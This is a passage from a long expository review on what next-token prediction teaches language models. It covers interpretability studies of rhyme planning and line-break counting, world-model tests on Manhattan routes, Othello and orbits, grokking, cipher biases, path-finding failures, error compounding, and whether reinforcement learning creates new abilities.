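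In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance or looks for one only when it reaches the end of a line. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. They then injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, changing the earlier words to lead up to it. Anticipating the rhyme helps even a model trained to predict one token at a time, because poets choose the words in the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind.

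The study covers one model and a few dozen poems. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the study as qualitative. They propose much simpler tests for this kind of planning and apply them to rhymes and question answering.

The most detailed account of a mechanism in a production model is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Much of the text on the web has a fixed line width, and predicting where its lines break requires knowing how many characters the current line contains. People see this at a glance, but a language model receives only token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

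In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word could be "tin", which would bring the total to 46, or "aluminum", which would bring it to 51. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and stores the count as a position along a curve in its activations. It stores the line width, which it gets from earlier lines, on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, rotate one curve against the other so that the heads respond when the two numbers differ by a certain amount. Later layers compare the resulting estimate of the space left with the length of the word the model is about to write.

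Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's activations. The curve for the character count lies mostly within six dimensions of the activations. Deleting those dimensions greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break but barely affected it elsewhere. Replacing the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for some other count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, and they compare these strings to visual illusions. The count is approximate, and probes that read it from an early layer are typically off by about five characters.

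Claude 3.5 Haiku has also been through post-training, so these studies can't by themselves show what a model learns from prediction. The link to prediction is fairly clear for line breaks, because even tiny models trained only to predict text can do the task when they have enough context. Still, line length is a fact about form, and Bender and Koller never denied that a system could learn form. The result counts against the view that a model learns only which words tend to follow which, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about aluminium.

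### Good routes from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether low loss reliably produces world models, using turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point and a destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "east". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Its next move was legal almost every time, and a probe could identify its current intersection from the activations in 91% of cases.

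However, the network did not treat places consistently. Two routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations. On a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1, the network scored 0.10 and a network trained on random routes scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that best fitted the random-route network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this result, because when they added mistakes to routes from the true map at the same rate as the network made them, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

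The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of moves, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-route network still produced valid routes every time when they replaced 10% of moves, and 74% of the time when they replaced 75%.

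The same group ran similar tests on two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games, which had supplied the striking intervention results, recognised equivalent positions well and played near-perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players, like shortest routes, visit only a narrow selection of the possible positions, so a predictor can do well without learning how the rest fit together. The claim that "the Othello network has a world model" is therefore mostly false of the network trained on championship games, though it is true of the one trained on random games.

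### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn that force law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position written as tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems outside its training data.

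They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law internally should learn this quickly and apply it everywhere, but this one did not. When a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers analysed the model's predictions, it found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. When the same program analysed predictions from a simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law each time.

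That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does, so a model can predict positions almost as well without representing the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the further training, since only the distance varies within an orbit. The transformer still failed to find the law. Three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did mostly badly when given an orbit with ten of its 450 force values and asked to fill in the rest. Newton's law is surely in their training data, so their failure was in recognising that it applied, though the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

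The same study found that Othello networks whose top move was legal over 99% of the time often gave the wrong board when trained further to output it. The wrong boards frequently had exactly the right legal moves, as if the networks had kept only as much of the board as the next move required. Such errors can occur even with high probe accuracy. At 99.6% per square, all 64 squares would be right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time if errors were independent. The partial board was still useful for another task. When trained to say which colour had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

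In *From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 reply to the orbit study, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the data entered the network. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues probed the published network and found that it had only partly learned this. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute the distances it needed to work out gravity.

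They therefore gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. With two positions, r₍ₜ₋₁₎ and r₍ₜ₎, the next one is approximately

r₍ₜ₊₁₎ ≈ 2r₍ₜ₎ − r₍ₜ₋₁₎ + a · Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to get the bend from something equivalent to the force. A linear probe then read the force almost perfectly, explaining 99.9% of its variation. With 100 positions, the figure for force was about 90%, but the probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. That network had apparently learned Kepler's description, and it predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one because fitting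 a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues studied an easier problem, with a single planet and a star of fixed mass. They used probes without interventions, so they showed that their networks contain the relevant quantities but did not test whether the networks rely on them. Even so, their result affects how to interpret the orbit study. Failing to find Newton's law in a network does not show that it has learned only surface statistics, since an ellipse is also a model of an orbit, though a less useful one for predicting what would happen with a second star.

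### What accuracy one step ahead implies

Perfect next-token prediction would show that a model has captured the things its text is about. For worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as a board game or a street map, the Manhattan study proves that a model recovers all the valid sequences if and only if it gets the set of valid next tokens exactly right after every valid sequence. Getting them nearly right guarantees almost nothing. The study's example is a version of Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, where the grid has 1,000 rows and play continues until it is full. A predictor that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one-seventh is wrong only if a column is full. Each column can hold between 0 and 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of positions. In all of these, the predictor names only legal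 moves, although it uses no information about the board.

Two positions can thus allow the same moves for more than a thousand turns before they differ. Tests of next-move prediction can't tell them apart. Training on next-move prediction does eventually provide a signal when a column fills up, but the signal is rare and depends on moves made long before.

Predicting many steps ahead introduces a separate problem, which people sometimes mistake for the lack of a world model. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, analyse networks that predict numbers, judged by squared error. Suppose each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best forecast multiplies the current value by 0.9, and its expected squared error is 1. Repeating this to forecast 16 steps ahead gives an expected error of

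(1 − 0.9³²) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.08

and Wang and colleagues measured 5.10. The forecaster knows everything about the process that can be known. Its error grows because the noise hasn't happened yet. To simulate the series properly, it would have to add fresh noise at each step.

A language model does something like this when it samples tokens, and exact next-token probabilities would give exact probabilities for whole texts. So the claim in Wang and colleagues' title doesn't apply directly to language models. Another of their experiments does apply, at least loosely. A point moves around a circle, and the network receives only its horizontal position, which doesn't show whether the point is moving up or down. Two versions of the network were trained to predict only the next step. Their error when forecasting 16 steps ahead was 0.778 with one reading as input and 0.056 with the last eight. One-step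 training was enough once the context contained the information needed to work out the state.

Changing the training objective can help a model merge equivalent histories. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through networks of 100 points. They compared internal states that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. In randomly connected networks, ordinary next-token training made these states only 0.03 more similar than chance, on a scale where identical states score 1. Training to predict the next two tokens raised this to 0.21, but it also encouraged false shortcuts. When a toy model learned the routes A to C to E and B to D to E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that appears in neither route, because C and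 D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues added training terms to discourage this.

Some researchers, most prominently Yann LeCun, conclude that models need to predict states of the world instead of tokens. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, answers that this confuses a model's interface with its representation. The Othello model takes in and produces tokens, but its activations encode the board. This is a good answer to the claim that token prediction makes a world model impossible. It doesn't explain why the Manhattan network's map was incoherent even though its activations also contained the current location.

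### From lookup to general rules

Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. Models contain many mechanisms, and different ones may handle different tasks or share the same task. The lowest mechanisms are passages memorised word for word, counts of short word sequences, and rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Above these, they distinguish three kinds: features that unite many descriptions of one thing, connections that link features to record facts and track changes, and compact procedures that replace a collection of memorised cases with a principle. The higher mechanisms don't displace the lower ones. The Othello network is a small example, since it has both a representation of the board and a late-game shortcut.

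Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example. Anthropic's researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95. The second path is a memorised table, but the model uses the same entry in very different settings. For instance, the entry becomes active when the model predicts the year of a journal article by adding a volume number ending in 6 to the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. To use the table here, the model first has to work out that the citation calls for addition.

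Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still deny that the model means anything by "1995". Beckmann and Queloz discuss the philosophical reply that an internal state represents something if training selected it for tracking that thing and the model relies on it to succeed. On this view, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can be wrong, as it was when Claude claimed to be the bridge, and being able to be wrong is part of having a concept. This won't satisfy those who hold that meaning requires an intention to communicate, and no probe or intervention described here could settle that disagreement. The claim about surface statistics is weaker, because it describes some of what these networks do but can't account for a network that plays correctly on a board no game could have produced.

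## When does prediction training produce a general method rather than a store of special cases?

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways. Whether a network learns a general method or a store of special cases depends on how varied the data is, how much the network can memorise, how long training lasts, and whether the learning procedure favours simple solutions. The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose training data the experimenters wrote themselves.

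### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. A task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The network sees eight numbers, x, followed by a target:

y = w · x + noise

The target is the weighted sum of the input numbers plus a little random noise. A prompt contains up to 16 input-target pairs with the same weights, and the network predicts each target from the pairs before it. Training uses squared error as the penalty because the targets are numbers, not tokens. The training weights always come from a fixed set of M tasks, and the test uses weights that did not appear in training.

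There are two ideal ways to do this. A predictor that knows only M tasks exist would check how well each one fits the examples so far, and average them accordingly:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. A predictor that allows for any weights would use ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to the examples while keeping the weights small. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the training tasks, but it also works on new ones.

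With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more training sequences without adding tasks. This made it specialise when there were between about 1,000 and 16,384 tasks, but brought it closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more.

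Above the threshold, the network solves new tasks, but its training loss is higher than it could have been. A perfect minimiser of that loss would still act as if only 32,768 tasks existed. On new tasks, the network also beat a version of the first predictor built to blur its stored tasks together by the best possible amount. This suggests that the network's success on new tasks isn't just a result of blurring together stored tasks it can't tell apart.

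Limited memory does seem to help, though. A smaller network's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making the network deeper or wider raised it. Widening the larger network made no difference. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Each time the number of weights per task doubled, from eight to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only about doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

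The threshold varies between setups. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a much simpler network, with a single layer of linear attention, needs only a small number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures diversity differently and also finds a shift from a specialised solution to a general one. All three studies are about linear functions, so a "new" task in them is a new set of weights, not a new kind of problem. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in web text.

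### Memorising first, generalising later

Below the threshold, the networks first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as they learned the individual training tasks. Stopping training early would have given a more general network.

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right, which is called grokking. The best-understood case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from 0 after 112, so that 112 + 3 = 2. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got every training example right but did very badly on the rest. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it got almost all the others right too.

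They then worked out what the network was doing. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a handful of whole numbers k. It combines the sines and cosines of two such angles using the identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which gives it the angle for the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This score is largest when c is correct, and a full turn of the clock does not change it. For a single k, some wrong answers score almost as high, but adding the scores for several values of k puts the right answer clearly ahead. The procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

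The circular method was developing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, but accuracy on new sums jumped only once weight decay had removed most of the memorisation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues think weight decay favoured the circular method because that method fits the data with smaller parameters.

That explanation is an example of a popular general idea, that learning prefers simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a precise version from statistics. Suppose that a learner weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they explain n examples. It then prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

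n · loss + λ · log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Take a complex solution with a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one's, and a λ that is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the extra complexity costs about 92, so the simple solution wins. The complex one overtakes it at around 117,000 examples. This theory describes an idealised learner, not gradient descent. It also suggests that with enough data, a store of special cases should eventually win whenever it fits better, and Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above their threshold. A store of 32,768 tasks is very complex and fits only slightly better than ridge regression, so it might take far more training than they tried.

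*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious problem for the simplicity account. The researchers trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are neighbours. A lookup table is enough for this, and on small graphs, wide networks formed one within two steps of gradient descent. Yet by about 100 steps they had arranged the points in a kind of map, where points far apart in the graph were also far apart in the network's representation. The training did not require the networks to represent distances. The map takes longer to find than the table and is no more compact, and it appeared even without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent strengthening some patterns before others in simple networks, but they leave open why it happens in transformers.

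### Compressing pictures with a text model

These networks each learned one kind of problem. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far a large language model's abilities extend beyond text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, so they had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compress small patches of photographs and short recordings of speech, both converted into characters.

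| Data | Chinchilla | Purpose-built format |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla is very unlikely to have memorised these pixels. It seems to have learned the regularities of each image patch or audio recording in context, from the part it had already seen, even though the data was very unlike its usual input. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia text could not do this, and their compressed images and audio were larger than the originals.

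The comparison is unfair to PNG and FLAC as compression formats because the percentages leave out the size of Chinchilla, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Opening the files requires the whole model. The comparison is still good evidence that training on varied text produced a general way of finding patterns in sequences.

### Likely answers are easier

A general method should work equally well whether or not the answer is a likely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this on tasks with exactly one right answer. In one, a model decodes a message by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet, so that "Fgnl urer!" becomes "Stay here!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the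 answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

How common a task is also matters. GPT-4 was much better at moving letters by 13 places than by 12, although the two are equally hard for anyone who applies the rule. Moving letters by 13 is a well-known joke cipher and is over 100 times more common on the web than moving them by 12.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the training objective. By Bayes' rule,

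P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) · P(answer)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second how likely it is as text. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. But if the model's unreliable decoding favours the right answer over a more ordinary sentence by only 20 to 1, and the ordinary sentence is 100 times more likely as text, the model will favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1. So the errors are compatible with a general method that is unreliable enough for the model's expectations about text to override it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts, and note that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially.

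OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better but showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was about equally good at common and rare versions of most tasks, partly because it made so few mistakes on either. When the experimenters made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also got acronyms right almost every time, whether they used the first or second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

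No study seems to have repeated the full comparison on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so how much of the effect remains is unknown. The closest recent evidence is in *Rashid* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts written in an unknown language with an unknown substitution cipher. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it consistently guessed English. This could reflect a preference for the familiar or a sensible choice of a common language when the model had good reason to be uncertain. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which a model has to name the alphabet shift used to encode a string of random letters. Every shift fits equally well, so a consistent preference for some of them can only come from the model.

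Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models learn general procedures. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that they mostly do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. His group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the results of another well-known critique, by researchers at Apple, to a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, so it can't have looked up the solution. Kambhampati's results are good evidence that the written steps needn't describe how a model reaches its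 answer, but they don't show whether it uses a general method internally.

### A shortcut that hides the plan

The models in the cipher results learned their task imperfectly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task that prediction training can fail to teach at all. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model is given a shuffled list of all the connections, along with a start at the center and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. The path from 7 to 31 might be 7, 12, 40, 5, 31.

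The only real choice is the first step, from 7 to 12. A person would start at the goal and trace the arm backwards, since each point has only one connection leading back towards the centre. But consider what happens in training:

1. The network predicts each point with the correct earlier points in view, a practice that researchers call teacher forcing. To predict 40, it sees 7 and 12.
2. It can find 40 by looking up the connection that leads out from 12. The same trick gives 5 and then 31, without any reference to the goal.
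3. It quickly learns this trick, after which those points contribute almost nothing to the loss.
4. Only the first step is left to teach it about the goal. Getting that step right means tracing the whole arm backwards, and a network that has learned part of this procedure does no better than one that has learned none of it.

If each of five stages has ten possible operations, there are 100,000 combinations. Only one lowers the loss, so gradient descent has nothing to guide it towards that one.

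Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks on 200,000 graphs to a perfect fit. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks picked the first step at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. The researchers trained some networks for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out the late generalisation seen in grokking. When given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal, which confirmed that they had learned the trick.

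Changing the training at least partly fixed the problem. Networks that had to write the path backwards, starting from the goal, learned the task well. Others had to predict the whole path with meaningless symbols in place of the correct earlier points, so they could not use the trick, and they succeeded on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that ordinary training could cause similar trouble with stories, where a writer has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict that appears earlier in the text. They did not test this, and Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, which is some evidence that models can learn to look ahead from real text.

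Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed the failure on graphs with as few as nine points, even with unlimited new examples. But ordinary next-token training succeeded after small changes to the task, such as naming a random point on the arm as the goal instead of always the last, or mixing arms of different lengths. Both changes give the network shorter versions of the same search, so it can learn the procedure in pieces. The shortcut was still available in these versions, so it alone doesn't explain the failure. However, none of the changes worked on larger graphs.

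Noroozizadeh and colleagues, including Nagarajan, later reported a more surprising success with networks that memorised the connections of one huge star graph during training, instead of being given a new graph in each prompt. The networks chose the right first step for arms whose full paths they had never seen, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 points. Their internal map already placed the points of each arm close together, so they could find the right arm in one step instead of through a long search.

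Other researchers change the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returns to the original task with 200,000 graphs and finds what it calls inconclusive signs that predicting the network's own future internal states helps it find a general solution. All these experiments use fairly small networks trained for the purpose, so they don't measure what the leading models of 2026 can do. A model that reasons before answering can also avoid the difficulty by writing the path backwards first. Frydenlund's small networks easily learned to do that when the training examples included the reversed path.

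### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is often confused with the path-finding failure. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably outside the set of correct ones, LeCun (2024) argues, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that an entire answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" without a major redesign, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this in September 2025.

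This argument is about errors that accumulate when a model generates text from its own earlier tokens. It applies even to a model that has learned to predict each token very well, and a program that checks the output and goes back after a mistake could correct such a model's errors. But path-finding networks fail at the first step, before errors can accumulate, and checking their output wouldn't teach them to plan.

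Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the argument's algebra is fine and the question is whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that models reasoning step by step sometimes reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that most tokens are easy and only a few, called key tokens, carry much risk of error. If 50 tokens in a text of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of error and the rest are safe, the whole text is correct 61% of the time, against 0.004% if all 1,000 carry that risk. But this only slows the decline in accuracy unless key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that they do, but the evidence they cite mostly gives a fixed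 proportion of about 9%, which still makes the decline exponential.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the decline directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the main test, made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time.

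The models' errors also became more frequent as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the training objective is responsible, because in ordinary text, a page full of mistakes is likely to contain more. The same sensitivity to likely text made unlikely messages hard to decode.

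Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By LeCun's formula, a model with an even chance of completing 2,100 steps would make an error about once in 3,000 steps. A small improvement in reliability therefore lets a model complete many more steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

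Models may still reach a limit on longer reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a depth of reasoning beyond which the accuracy of four open models falls below a chosen level, and fine-tuning on reasoning of the best length recovered less than three percentage points. It recommends handing such work to external tools. For a long calculation, for example, a model can write a short program instead of doing every step itself. LeCun may therefore be right that errors limit unaided generation, but the limit is much further away than the formula suggested in 2024, and it applies less to systems that can check their work.

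### When generality appears

Varied data is the most consistent condition for learning a general method, but it isn't enough. Frydenlund's networks were trained on an endless supply of different graphs and still failed until some of the examples were easier. Networks learn ridge regression more easily because each additional pair in the prompt makes the same problem slightly harder, and a partly correct method lowers the loss. Gradient descent seems to need both enough variety that storing special cases works poorly and a series of partial successes that leads to the general method.

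For common skills, web text often includes a range of examples, such as short and long sums, and worked steps, such as those in many proofs. It provides these much less reliably where people publish only the finished result. This would explain why models can have a general method for one task and a set of shortcuts for another that looks no harder to us. It also suggests that writing out the missing steps could sometimes help a model learn a general method more than adding further finished examples would.

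## How much of present ability comes from prediction, and how much from later training?

By late 2026, language models were doing mathematics and software work far beyond the arithmetic GPT-3 could do. In May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents given the questions behind two unpublished research papers completed all the engineering without human help. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their own research group, Epoch AI, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the best models scored 65% on average.

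These systems were trained by prediction and then by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their success what prediction alone can produce. The gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that reinforcement learning adds a lot. But we can't tell from that gap whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes the base model's existing ones reliable.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

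Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which researchers call "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model writes a complete solution to a problem. A program then compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward r is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average reward:

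J(θ) = E[r]

A common method, GRPO, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences, then makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable.

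If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Prediction training avoids this because the text supplies the right token even when the network gave it almost no probability. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, which is why sceptics say it creates nothing. But the model changes during training, so its later attempts may include solutions that the original model would practically never have written.

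### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the sceptical view by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

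In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one, for a score of 50%.

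Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models they had started from solved more when given many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

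A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In a set of school mathematics, the base model solved 25 problems only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, though for only two problems, and the base model seemed likely to produce such solutions itself.

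The experiments on code and images started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare reinforcement learning with a true base model. Distillation did widen the range of solvable problems. A small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its own base model at every number of attempts. Distillation still trains by prediction, since the small model learns to predict the tokens of the larger model's solutions. Later training can therefore add abilities through the original objective, if there is better text to predict.

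Results from 2026 support parts of the sceptical view. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that, given up to 64 attempts at factual questions, models did much better after reinforcement learning than before it, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. It concludes that training mostly made it easier for models to recall facts they already stored. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's final output probabilities but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

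Describing an ability as "already in the base model" can be misleading for long tasks, though. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. If a capability is something a model can reliably do, this training created one, even though the model learned no new step. The distinction between making steps reliable and creating abilities is therefore less clear for long tasks than for short ones.

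### Skills the starting model did not show

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest report of a new skill. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it, so no model could already have read solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the program had to recognise tapes containing a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

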